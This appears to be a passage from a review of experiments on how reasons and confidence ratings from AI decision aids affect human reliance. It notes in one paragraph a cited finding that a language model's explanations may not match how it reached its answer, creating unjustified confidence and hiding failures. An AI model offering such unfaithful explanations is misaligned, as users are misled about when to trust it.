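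Reasons also have to reflect what the system actually did. The calculation in the vehicle task was the aid's own, including its mistakes, whereas a language model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that such explanations can create unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures. Bansal's finding that explanations made people accept right and wrong answers alike is consistent with readers treating any fluent reason as a sign of competence.

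The tasks also differed in how much people knew compared with the aid. In the vehicle task, students working alone were right more often than the aid (83% versus 75%), and they had all the information needed to correct it. In the visual puzzles, people working alone were right less than half as often as the AI, so they often had no better answer, whatever the display showed.

The value of confidence ratings depends heavily on how much the aid's accuracy differs between high and low ratings. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, who did benefit, had an aid that was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low, so they gained by rejecting low-confidence advice. The vehicle aid's ratings stood for 90% and 60%, so even its less confident advice was more likely to be right than wrong, and people had to judge each case for themselves. Caskade's ratings covered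 an even narrower range, and the fact-checker's certainty did not indicate which verdicts were correct. Several of the null results for confidence therefore come from ratings that could not have helped much.

Workload may also matter. Graded alarms improved decisions in experiments where people also had other tasks. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people depend more on a confidence signal when they have less time to verify the advice. In the vehicle, ship, fact-checking and puzzle experiments, people had only one task. They had up to 25 seconds for each vehicle and five minutes for each claim, which gave them time to read reasons.

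Giving people reasons doesn't seem to make up for a lack of time or the distraction of other work. According to the 2025 paper by Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency didn't offset the harm that a second task or severe time pressure did to decisions in earlier vehicle experiments. None of the experiments that gave people both reasons and confidence also gave them other urgent work, although a confidence figure should have its greatest advantage over reasons in those conditions because it is short.
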